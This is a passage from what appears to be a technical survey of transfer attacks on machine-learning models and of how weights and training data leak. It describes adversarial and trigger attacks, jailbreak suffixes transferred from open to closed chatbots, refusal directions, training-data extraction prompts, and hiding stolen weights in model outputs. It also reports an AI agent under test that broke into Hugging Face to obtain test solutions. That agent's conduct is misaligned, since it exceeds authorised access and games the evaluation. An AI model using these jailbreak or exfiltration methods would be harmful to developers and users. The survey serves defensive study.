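The formula treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for small changes or nearly linear models. An attacker also can't calculate the cosine without the target's gradient, so the formula is better for explaining why an attack succeeded or failed than for predicting whether it will succeed.

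The rise in loss also depends on ‖g‖, the length of the target's gradient. A target whose output changes slowly with its input is harder to fool, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues reduced this length with regularisation, a training penalty on large weights.

Regularising the surrogate also helped the attacker. Retraining a complicated model on a different sample of the same data can change its loss a lot, so an attack built on it may exploit a quirk the target does not share. Simpler surrogates varied less, and attacks built on them transferred better on average.

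Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s and on detectors of malicious Android apps, using models that ranged from linear classifiers to small neural networks. The better the surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the surrogate attack came to doing as much damage as an attack using the real weights.

They also attacked random forests, which classify inputs with many small decision trees and have no gradient for an attacker to follow. Attacks prepared on other models fooled the forests that read digits. For example, one tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests that detected malware were much harder to fool, because the attacker changed only a few features of each app and usually did not affect most of the trees.

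The cosine leaves open why two separately trained models should have similar gradients at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the reason lies in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, and consider a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

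E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The shape of a dog's ears is probably a robust feature, because small changes to the image can't alter it much. A faint pattern in the fur might predict "dog" just as well, but an attacker can erase it or turn it into the pattern that goes with "cat". Ordinary training favors any feature that helps predict the label, so it doesn't distinguish between the two.

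To test whether such non-robust features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They chose a wrong class for each picture in CIFAR-10, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and labelled it with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

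The new network got 63.3% right when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random. It got 43.7% right when they had used a fixed rule, such as every dog becoming a cat, even though the visible content then pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The same training on normal pictures gave 95.3%. A network that learned only from the visible content should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%, so this one must have learned from the small alterations. They therefore contained real information about how a classifier identifies cats and dogs.

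This would explain transfer. If the useful but fragile patterns are in the data, two networks that learn from similar data will tend to pick up the same ones, and a change that disturbs a pattern will affect both. To test this, the researchers altered pictures with one network, a ResNet-50, and trained five other architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The architectures that learned most from them were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five architectures are not many, but other work that the researchers cite also supports this explanation. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and networks learned nothing useful from them. Those examples also show that shared features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

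*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) extended this idea. If robust features are more similar across networks than fragile ones, an attacker should do better with a surrogate that has gone through adversarial training, because an attack on it has to change robust features. In the paper's tests, attacks prepared on such surrogates transferred better than those prepared on ordinary ones.

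### What the exact data adds to similar data

A leak of the training set might not help an attacker who already has similar data, if the features that matter are present in any large sample. The digit experiment by Demontis and colleagues supports this. They trained the target on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and the attacks still transferred. The attacks transferred about as well when the surrogates had only a fifth of that data. But telling an 8 from a 9 is an easy task, and a small sample may contain nearly everything there is to learn about it.

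Richards and colleagues systematically varied how much the attacker's data and classes overlapped with the target's. They noted that most earlier studies gave the attacker the target's exact training data and classes but no knowledge of the model. They thought the reverse was more realistic, since companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data.

They trained the target and the surrogate with the same architecture, each on half of the available data. The two models shared from 0% to 100% of their training pictures and from 0% to 100% of their classes, though always at least two classes in the main tests. Each model always had the same amount of data, so a bigger training set could not explain a better result. They repeated each combination five times, attacked the surrogate with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, and measured how far the target's accuracy fell. The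 table lists how strongly the attack's success correlated with each kind of overlap, from −1 (always in the opposite direction) to 1 (always in the same direction).

| Test set | Correlation with shared data | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10 classes of clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | 0.82 | 0.22 |

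On the two sets with 100 classes, having the target's own training pictures clearly helped. On CIFAR-10 it seemed to hurt, and on CIFAR-100 the attack worked better when the models had fewer classes in common. The researchers had no explanation for these reversals. The results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may differ because CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class and CIFAR-100 has only 500. With fewer pictures per class, the choice of pictures probably has more effect on what a model learns.

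The attacker in these tests had a generous perturbation budget of ε = 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is nearly ten times the common limit of 8/255 for small colour photographs, and the change would be obvious to anyone. Even so, the attacks were far from reliable. On Mini-ImageNet, with half the classes and three quarters of the data in common, accuracy fell by 35 percentage points, more than for any neighbouring combination.

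Results also varied more from run to run when few classes overlapped. PGD tends to push a picture towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, for example from one breed of dog to another. If the target model has no class for that other breed, the change may not fool it.

Richards and colleagues therefore changed the attack. At each step, the masked version hides the surrogate's scores for a random selection of classes and uses the remaining scores to work out how to change the picture. It does this for 100 different selections and averages the results, so the final picture does not depend on any one wrong class. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, this nearly removed the effect of shared classes, and success now rose steadily with the amount of shared data. An attacker can run the masked attack on their own computers between two models that share no data and few classes, and treat the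 result as a cautious estimate of its success against the real target. The researchers also tried it on ImageNet, but had the resources for only a single run with up to a tenth of the classes in common.

Surprisingly, they also found that when both the surrogate and the target had gone through adversarial training, the target did worse under attack than an ordinary model, by as much as 5.9 percentage points when few classes overlapped. They suggest that a model trained this way learns to resist attacks aimed at its own classes, and that attacks from a surrogate with other classes look different. But they used a fast one-step version of the training and a very large attack budget, so the result may not apply to the best defended models.

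### Triggers made from clean training data

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data*, used training data for a different kind of attack, which they call CleanSheet. Instead of altering each picture separately and invisibly, the attacker makes one visible patch, or trigger, that turns any picture into the class of the attacker's choice. It works like the trigger in a backdoor attack, except that nobody has tampered with the training. The altered picture is

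x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δ

where the mask M marks where the trigger goes and Δ is its pattern. The attacker searches for the M and Δ that most often make the surrogates answer with the chosen class, with a penalty that keeps the trigger small. No budget ε limits how much a pixel may change.

The finished triggers contain recognisable parts of the chosen class. A trigger for "elephant" would use features the models have learned to treat as typical of elephants, such as tusks or a trunk. Ge and colleagues showed 50 altered pictures to 20 volunteers. More than 95% could still name the true class. About 86% noticed the triggers, though about 60% considered the pictures normal and took the triggers for watermarks or poor image quality.

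Different networks learn somewhat different things from the same data, so the attacker trains four surrogates with different architectures and uses two techniques to find what they have in common. In the first, called distillation, the most accurate surrogate after each round of training becomes the teacher, and the others learn from its probabilities as well as from the correct labels. In the second, the attacker passes the trigger from one surrogate to the next, adjusts it for each, and averages the results.

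These techniques account for much of the attack's success. An attacker with the complete CIFAR-10 training set succeeded against four test networks 25% to 53% of the time without the techniques and 93% to 99% of the time with them.

The triggers made with the complete training data worked on average 98.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100, 95.0% on photographs of house numbers and 91.8% on road signs. When the researchers printed altered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographed them with a phone, the average fell to 68.2%.

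For ImageNet, they assumed that the attacker had about 10% of the training data, the pictures for 100 of the 1,000 classes. They report an average success rate of 70.3%, but this counts an attack as successful if the chosen class is anywhere among the model's five best guesses. An attacker who needs the chosen class to be the model's best guess would succeed less often, with rates in their table ranging from 14.8% to 59.5% across 15 networks and averaging about 43%.

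Ge and colleagues also measured how much access to the target model would help the attacker. On one ImageNet network, the success rate for the best guess rose from 53.8% to 98.6% when they prepared the trigger with that access. They call this network ResNet-32 in the text but list the 53.8% under ResNet-34 in the table. For a second network, ResNet-18, they give a starting rate of 40.4% in the text and 58.3% in the table. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, but on either set of figures, an attacker with only the training data did much worse than one with the weights.

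An attacker may not need the target's own data. When the attacker and target used completely separate halves of the training set, the triggers worked 93.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% on CIFAR-100. According to the paper's text, success was always high and increased with the overlap, but the results in the table are less regular. On CIFAR-100, three combinations with some shared data gave 51%, 39% and 65%, all lower than with no shared data. With the largest overlap, success reached 98.2% on CIFAR-100 and 92.7% on CIFAR-10, the latter no better than with separate data.

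Richards and colleagues found roughly this pattern, in which the exact pictures helped on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. The evidence here is weaker than theirs because the models with more overlap also had more training data.

Ge and colleagues recommend protecting the training data as the most effective defence. Their own results with separate data count against this, at least for models that recognise common objects, because an attacker can collect other pictures of cats and lorries. Secrecy should matter more for data with no public equivalent, such as medical records. Adversarial training did better in their tests. The triggers worked between 6% and 34% of the time against seven CIFAR-100 models that had gone through it, even though these models had been trained to resist small changes to every pixel, not patches.

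### Commercial image services

In laboratory tests, the surrogate and the target usually have similar architectures and the same list of classes. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), Mao, Fu and colleagues tried transfer attacks on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba (Aliyun), whose models and training data they did not know. They trained their surrogates on about 5,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. Then they altered 200 pictures in 180 ways, varying the surrogate and the attack method, and sent all 36,000 results to the services.

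Such a service returns several labels with a confidence score for each, and it might call a baseball "sphere" or "sports". The researchers therefore listed by hand which labels were acceptable for each picture. They counted an attack as a success if no acceptable label had a confidence above 50% for Google and Amazon, or above 10% for the other two.

Averaged over all the methods, the attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time against Google, 19.3% against Baidu, 7.1% against Amazon and 6.4% against Alibaba. The wrong label the attacker wanted appeared in 3% to 10% of the answers, sometimes next to a correct one. Mao and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the services, because they tested few classes and chose the acceptable labels themselves.

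Several rules from laboratory studies did not hold. Simple surrogates were not generally better, and within one family of networks, a medium-sized one beat both smaller and larger ones. Adversarially training the surrogate made no consistent difference. The one-step gradient attack transferred better than PGD, although PGD is much stronger against a model whose weights the attacker has. PGD's many small steps may fit the picture too closely to the surrogate's peculiarities.

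In another test, the researchers randomly raised or lowered every colour value by 0.1 instead of using gradients. They tried again, up to 1,000 times, until the surrogate made a mistake. The resulting pictures fooled Google 39.1% of the time, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and Amazon 16.5%. All four rates are higher than the averages for the gradient attacks, though those averages include several methods that keep their changes as small as possible.

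Random noise should have done badly if copying the target's gradient were all that mattered. Some of the success counted as transfer in such tests may be the effect of heavy noise, which makes a picture harder for any model to recognise. A tester can check for this by sending equally strong noise unrelated to the surrogate.

### From open-weight models to closed ones

Few attackers could train a surrogate for a large commercial model, even if they had its training data. They can instead use an open-weight model, which is already trained, probably on much of the same public text and pictures.

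Most recent work of this kind concerns vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models contain an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. Several encoders are public, and the best known is CLIP. The attacker picks an original picture x and a second picture x_t with the content that the model should see, for example a photograph of a dog and one of a car. The attacker then looks for an altered picture x′ that solves

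min over x′ of Σⱼ Wⱼ · Lⱼ(fⱼ(x′), fⱼ(x_t)), with every value of x′ within ε of x

Here fⱼ is the j-th public encoder, Lⱼ measures the distance between two of its outputs, and Wⱼ is that encoder's weight. The altered picture still looks like the dog, but the encoders represent it much as they represent the car. If the closed model's encoder works similarly, the model will describe a car.

Using several encoders helps because a change that works on all of them is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which attacks AI agents that must stay within a price limit, reports rounded success rates against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack worked 13% or 16% of the time with a single open model as surrogate, 41% with two, and only 45% with four. Success also depended on the type of encoder. The attack worked 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder and 52% on a closely related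 one, but only 45% and 39% on two encoders of other designs. The paper calls this comparison preliminary.

Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested 15 models from seven developers in May 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They prepared the images on three CLIP encoders, which served as surrogates, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one. Before each step, their method filters the gradient to weaken the fine-grained part, which tends to be specific to the surrogate, and keep the coarse part, which models are more likely to share. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) follows the same reasoning. An attack transfers if its direction also raises the target's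 loss, so the attacker should remove whatever is specific to the surrogate.

Yuan and colleagues asked the closed model to describe both the altered picture and the one with the intended content, then had GPT-4o rate how similar the descriptions were. They counted an attack as successful if the rating was above 0.5. Their method beat the best earlier one on every closed model, by 12.3 percentage points on Claude Opus 4.6, 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and smaller margins on the OpenAI and Google models.

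Transfer to the strongest models is still difficult. Jia, Qin and colleagues wrote in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) that existing attacks had only limited effect on advanced closed models. To improve transfer, they vary the picture's brightness and colour balance while preparing it, so that the attack depends less on how one encoder handles light and colour. They also match small regions of the two pictures, and loosen the match where a region has no good counterpart. They report better results than earlier methods on open and closed models.

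Attacks on text transfer less reliably. Attackers usually run a method such as GCG on an open-weight model to produce a string of tokens, called a suffix, which they append to a forbidden request to a closed model. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chatbot, to prepare a single suffix for many requests. The suffix worked on 82% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It did better than suffixes from earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo and two versions of Google's Gemini, but its success rates on those models were still low. All of these targets were old when the paper appeared, so the 82% result is weak evidence about current chatbots.

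A small change to the target model can stop a suffix from working. *Snare* (2026) prepared suffixes on open-weight models and tried them on versions of the same models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. The success rate dropped to zero. The paper proposes a defence against suffixes, so the result may not extend to ordinary fine-tuning. If it does, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model gets some protection against suffixes that attackers have prepared on the original.

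Researchers have looked for the text equivalent of shared features inside the models. Many chatbots have a refusal direction, a pattern in their internal numbers that grows stronger when they are about to refuse. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found three properties that go along with transfer:

- how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix
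- how far the suffix pushes the model away from that direction
- how much the suffix changes the internal numbers in other directions

A suffix that worked on one request was not much more likely to work on another just because the two had similar meanings. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) likewise attributes transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally. Both explanations resemble the one for pictures, but developers add refusals late in training, each in their own way. Two chatbots could therefore have learned similar things from similar text and still differ in what makes them refuse.

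### Attackers who can also change the data

An attacker who can alter the training data as well as read it can plan the alteration in advance. In the simplest case, the attacker adds one doctored example x′ to the data D and wants the finished model to make as many mistakes as possible. The attacker has to solve

max over x′ of L(w*), where w* are the weights that training on D and x′ produces

Here L is the model's loss on a separate set of normal examples. To evaluate a candidate x′, the attacker needs to know how training would turn out with x′ included. An attacker who has the training data can work this out privately by training a surrogate model. Without the data, they must guess what the rest of the training set looks like.

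Demontis and colleagues tested this by adding up to 125 doctored digits to 500 normal ones. Poison prepared on one model often damaged others too, and sometimes did more damage than poison prepared on the target itself. The best surrogates were usually regularised as strongly as the target, whereas simpler surrogates had been better for adversarial examples. Random forests were fairly resistant, and so were neural networks when the poison came from simple linear surrogates.

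A backdoor is a more practical aim than general damage, because the model keeps working normally until the trigger appears. Ge and colleagues cite a conventional backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 that altered 5% of the training data and succeeded 97.3% of the time. CleanSheet reached 98.7% on the same data without any tampering. But an attacker who tampers with the data can choose almost any trigger, including a small and inconspicuous one, while CleanSheet has to use patterns the model has already learned.

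## How weights and training data leak, and what keeps them in

An attacker needs the target model's weights to follow its gradient, or its training data to train a good surrogate. In the documented cases, getting them has rarely taken much skill. Owners have shipped models to customers, lent them to testers, left storage open to the internet or relied on a supplier that criminals then broke into. Some have published their models, or built private models from ones that anybody can download.

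### Models that run on the customer's device

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs against a list of known child-abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would run NeuralHash, a neural network that reduces a picture to a 96-bit fingerprint, which should stay the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Apple had put the network into the iPhone's operating system the previous December. On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published instructions for extracting it and converting it to a standard format. Within hours Cory Cornelius, a researcher at Intel, posted a grey, noisy image with the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog.

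Anish Athalye, who had earlier broken the defences that hide their gradients, soon released a program that adjusts one picture until its NeuralHash fingerprint matches another's. The last step of NeuralHash keeps only the signs of 96 numbers, which leaves no usable gradient, so the program replaces that step with a smooth approximation and uses the approximation's gradient.

Apple replied that the extracted network was not the final version, that it would look at an account only after about 30 matches, and that a second fingerprint, computed on its own servers, would catch forgeries. The second fingerprint was the better safeguard because Apple never had to release it, so a forger could only design images to fool another model and hope they fooled this one too. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, after long criticism over privacy.

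A leaked model can be useful even to an attacker who computes no gradients. In 2019 researchers at the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber examined Cylance's malware detector, which runs on the customer's computer. They read the program's code and detailed logs and found that it favored files resembling certain trusted programs, including a computer game. They then copied text from the game and added it to the end of malicious files, the same trick as adding "meeting" to an advertisement. Nearly 90% of 384 malicious programs got past the detector this way. Cylance disputed that the bypass was universal, and changed the product.

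Encrypting a model stored on a device gives limited protection, because the device has to decrypt the model to run it and the attacker owns the device. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun and colleagues (2021) searched nearly 47,000 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that contained machine-learning models. Of these, 41% stored the model unprotected in the app's files. The researchers also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them, mostly by copying the model from memory after the app had decrypted it.

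### Testers, insiders and open storage

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023, and offered the weights only to researchers who applied for them. A week later somebody posted a link to download the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, and the code-hosting site GitHub removed a tool for downloading the weights, but the copies were on a file-sharing network, which has no owner who could delete them. That July Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

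A language model from the French developer Mistral also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it under the name Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both companies had given their weights to outsiders, so the leaks didn't require a break-in, only one recipient willing to share the file. If 1,000 testers each independently have a 0.1% chance of passing the file on, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

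Leaks by employees are harder to prevent because some employees need access to do their work. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing clusters to a personal account. The charges did not concern model weights, but the case shows that someone with ordinary access can take a large amount of confidential material over many months.

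Some leaks come from storage mistakes. Ben-Sasson and Greenberg of the security firm Wiz described one in *38TB of Data Accidentally Exposed by Microsoft AI Researchers* (2023). Microsoft's researchers had published a link for downloading image-recognition models, but it opened the entire storage account instead of one folder. The account also held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The data had been exposed since 2020.

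The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files. An intruder could have planted malicious code in the models to attack people who downloaded them. Wiz did not report that anyone had done so, and Microsoft said that no customer data had been exposed.

Such a mistake can also expose data only within a company. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta halted a programme that collected detailed records of its employees' computer work for AI training, after the records became visible to the whole company. Any employee could then have leaked them.

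### Private models with a public parent

Most companies fine-tune a public base model instead of training a large model from scratch, so an attacker who recognises the base already has most of the private model. Mensch said, for example, that Mistral had retrained Miqu from Llama 2.

How much is left to steal depends on the method of fine-tuning. With LoRA's small set of additional weights, the finished model uses

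W = W₀ + BA

in place of each original weight matrix W₀. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 131,072 numbers together. The company has kept 0.8% of the matrix secret, and anyone can download the rest.

An attacker can sometimes fool an image model using only the part of it that is public. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers whose makers had copied the first layers of a public network unchanged and trained only the last ones. Suppose a company has built a face-recognition system this way, and Ben wants it to identify him as Ana. He runs both their photographs through the public layers on his own computer and records the resulting numbers. Then he makes small changes to his own photograph until its numbers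 nearly match hers. The private layers receive only those numbers, so the system will probably identify him as Ana, whatever the private weights are. The paper also shows how to work out from a few queries which public network a system was built on.

The owner can weaken this attack by retraining all the layers, but that costs more. For language models, even a small private addition may help, since LoRA was enough to stop the suffixes in the *Snare* tests. However, fine-tuning is more likely to change a model's refusals than its ability to recognise a face, because refusal is a shallower behaviour.

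### What the breaches of 2026 exposed

Three companies that hold other people's models or data reported intrusions in 2026. Their statements are far from enough to show that the intruders took weights and training sets, and the companies revised them as the investigations went on.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that an intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, which made one of the site's data-processing machines run the intruder's code, and spread from there to several internal clusters. The intruder accessed "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, according to the company. It found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but that finding doesn't cover what the intruder read.

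Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more specific timeline from Hugging Face. According to the timeline, the intruder read five customer datasets, apparently connected with tests of hacking skill, and no other customer-facing models or datasets were affected. The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for this skill, and Hugging Face believes it broke in to find the test's solutions. Neither the timeline nor the earlier statement reports that anyone took private weights.

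Mercor hires experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026, attackers published doctored versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI services. These versions stole login credentials from the computers that installed them, and Mercor was one of the victims. The Record reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. Fortune (2026) mentioned unconfirmed reports that this data might include datasets used by Mercor's customers.

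After its investigation, Mercor (2026) said in June that the impact on customer information was "very limited" because many customers work on their own platforms. It did not say whether the affected information included any training data, so a theft of training data from Mercor remains possible but unconfirmed.

The clearest evidence comes from Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them fine-tune their own. On 6 October, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company first said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. On 9 November, it said the intruder had accessed secrets (such as passwords and access keys), datasets and incomplete model weights belonging to a limited set of accounts.

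*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) links these losses to the first intrusion. On 24 October, an intruder also got into Fireworks AI's development machines through an outside cloud provider. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) lists datasets among what that intruder reached.

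"Incomplete" could mean a model that was still in training or a file with parts missing. An unfinished model may give an attacker a good surrogate for the finished one, but half the layers of a network are of little use unless the rest are public, as they might be if the customer had fine-tuned a public base model.

Not all the datasets were training data either. *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), a notice from the workplace app maker Notion, says that Notion's exposed data included chat transcripts that Fireworks had sorted for a feature about customers' use of AI. Fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion about a dataset that turned out to hold synthetic test data, but it didn't warn that customer data might be involved until 6 November. David reports that another customer, the coding company Cursor, lost records of coding agents' work because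 a key Cursor had given Fireworks opened the store that held them.

Fireworks connects the first intruders with a criminal trade in stolen access to language models, in which the buyers run queries and the victim gets the bill. Greig cites cases in which the charges passed $100,000 in a day. These intruders probably did not come for the models themselves, and a customer's weights may be worth less to them than an access key, but a gang that has the weights can still sell them.

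### Training data that comes out of the model

Models memorise some of their training data, so an attacker can sometimes get it without access to the owner's storage. When a passage occurs many times in the training text, a language model can best predict the next token by reproducing the passage.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) defines a passage as extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. The researchers compared the models' output with about ten terabytes of text from the web and counted text as memorized only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched exactly.

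ChatGPT at the time recited almost no training data when asked normally. The researchers asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", for ever. After several hundred repetitions, it often began to produce other text, some of which was training data, including people's names and contact details. This prompt made it produce training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. With $200 worth of queries, the researchers collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The training that turned the model into a polite assistant had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

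OpenAI blocked that prompt, but other prompts followed. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025 by giving them the opening of a book and asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 96% once jailbroken. GPT-4.1 resisted much longer and stopped after 4%.

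An attacker who has the weights can measure memorisation instead of hunting for it. They feed in the start of a passage, read off the probability that the model gives to each following token, and multiply these together. If the result is p, the passage will appear at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of reproducing it at least once in 100 attempts. Using such per-attempt probabilities, Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B would correctly complete 42% of the 50-token passages in the same novel more than half the time. Leaking a model's weights therefore also leaks some of its training data.

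Extracted training data is of modest use to someone who wants to fool the model. Nasr and colleagues estimated that they might have extracted about a gigabyte by spending more money, but training sets run to terabytes, and the passages that can be extracted are largely those that occur often, such as famous books and standard licences. Nobody could train a good surrogate for a chatbot on them. Extraction is a greater danger to people whose details are in the data, and to a company whose fine-tuning set is small, secret and repeated many times in training.

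Membership inference gives an attacker less, but may suit this purpose better. It tests whether a given example was in the training set. Models are usually more confident about examples they were trained on, so the simplest method is to check for an unusually low loss. But an easy picture has a low loss even if the model wasn't trained on it.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this. They trained many surrogates, half of them with the example in question and half without it, and recorded how confident each was in the correct label. This gives two bell curves. The attacker then looks up the target's confidence and computes

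Λ = (height of the "with" curve) / (height of the "without" curve)

A large Λ means the target behaves like a model that has seen the example. The researchers set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged only one in 1,000 pictures from outside the training set. At that threshold, the test identified 8.4% of the training pictures for a CIFAR-10 model and 27.6% for a CIFAR-100 model. This fits the transfer results of Richards and colleagues, in which having the exact training pictures helped the attacker on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10.

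The method has worked less well on large language models. Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that existing tests barely beat guessing on models trained on a large public text collection. One reason is that these models see most passages only once or a few times. Hayes and colleagues did better in 2025 by training many surrogate models, but the improvement was limited and the training took a lot of computation.

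However, an attacker does not need to be right about every example. One who suspects that a company trained its classifier on a particular public collection can test a few thousand pictures from it and see whether more of them than expected appear to be members. If so, the attacker can download the collection and train a surrogate on it.

### Keeping the weights in

The standard reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tapping hardware, and noted that most have precedents in other industries. They also set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

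| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations of the leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
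| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Much of the advice for the lower levels is ordinary good practice: keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely guarded systems, giving few people access to them, and having those people use the model through a narrow interface instead of reading the file. No company could reach the fifth level in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues thought doing so would require help from national security agencies.

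Developers have since adopted the scale as a common measure. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended level 2 for models that could help with biological or chemical weapons and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter standard of its own, meant to protect against criminal groups and most insiders but not the most sophisticated state attackers. The SL5 Task Force has been working out what a level 5 data centre would need.

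The table measures attackers' resources in people and months, which may become a poor guide to what they can do. The agent that entered Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 recorded actions in four and a half days, with nobody directing them. If one person can rent that much labour, more attackers will be able to mount operations that the table lists as possible only for syndicates.

One of Anthropic's measures is to limit outbound traffic, which slows theft because language models are so large. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under six hours. If the owner lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the guarded machines, copying takes 231 days, which gives the owner time to notice. A thief who first rounds each weight to half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse,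 still needs 58 days.

The limit has to leave room for the model's answers, which are much smaller than the model. A billion tokens a day is about four gigabytes, or 46 kilobytes a second. A thief inside the system could hide pieces of the weights in those answers. In 2025, Rinberg and colleagues proposed having a second computer repeat some of the model's work and flag answers the model would have been very unlikely to give. In their tests, this slowed the theft more than 200-fold.

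None of this protects a small model. A common image classifier with 25 million weights takes up about 100 megabytes and could be copied out through the same narrow connection in 17 minutes. Gradient attacks work most reliably against image classifiers, so their owners have to rely on access control instead.

Hardware can narrow access further through confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in storage and memory and decrypts them only inside the processor. The owner's key server releases the decryption key only after checking the processor's built-in signature, which shows that the processor is genuine and running approved software. A host such as Fireworks could then run a customer's model without letting its own staff, or an intruder with their passwords, read the weights.

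Confidential computing depends on nobody tampering with the machine. In October 2025, in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers placed a home-made device, built for less than $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory and extracted the secret keys behind Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. With these keys they could also pass off an unprotected Nvidia AI chip as a protected one. Intel and AMD regard physical attacks as outside what the technology promises, which leaves owners exposed if their models run in another company's building. Confidential computing also doesn't stop attackers from probing a model through its web portal, because the protected model still has to answer queries.

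### Legal duties to protect weights

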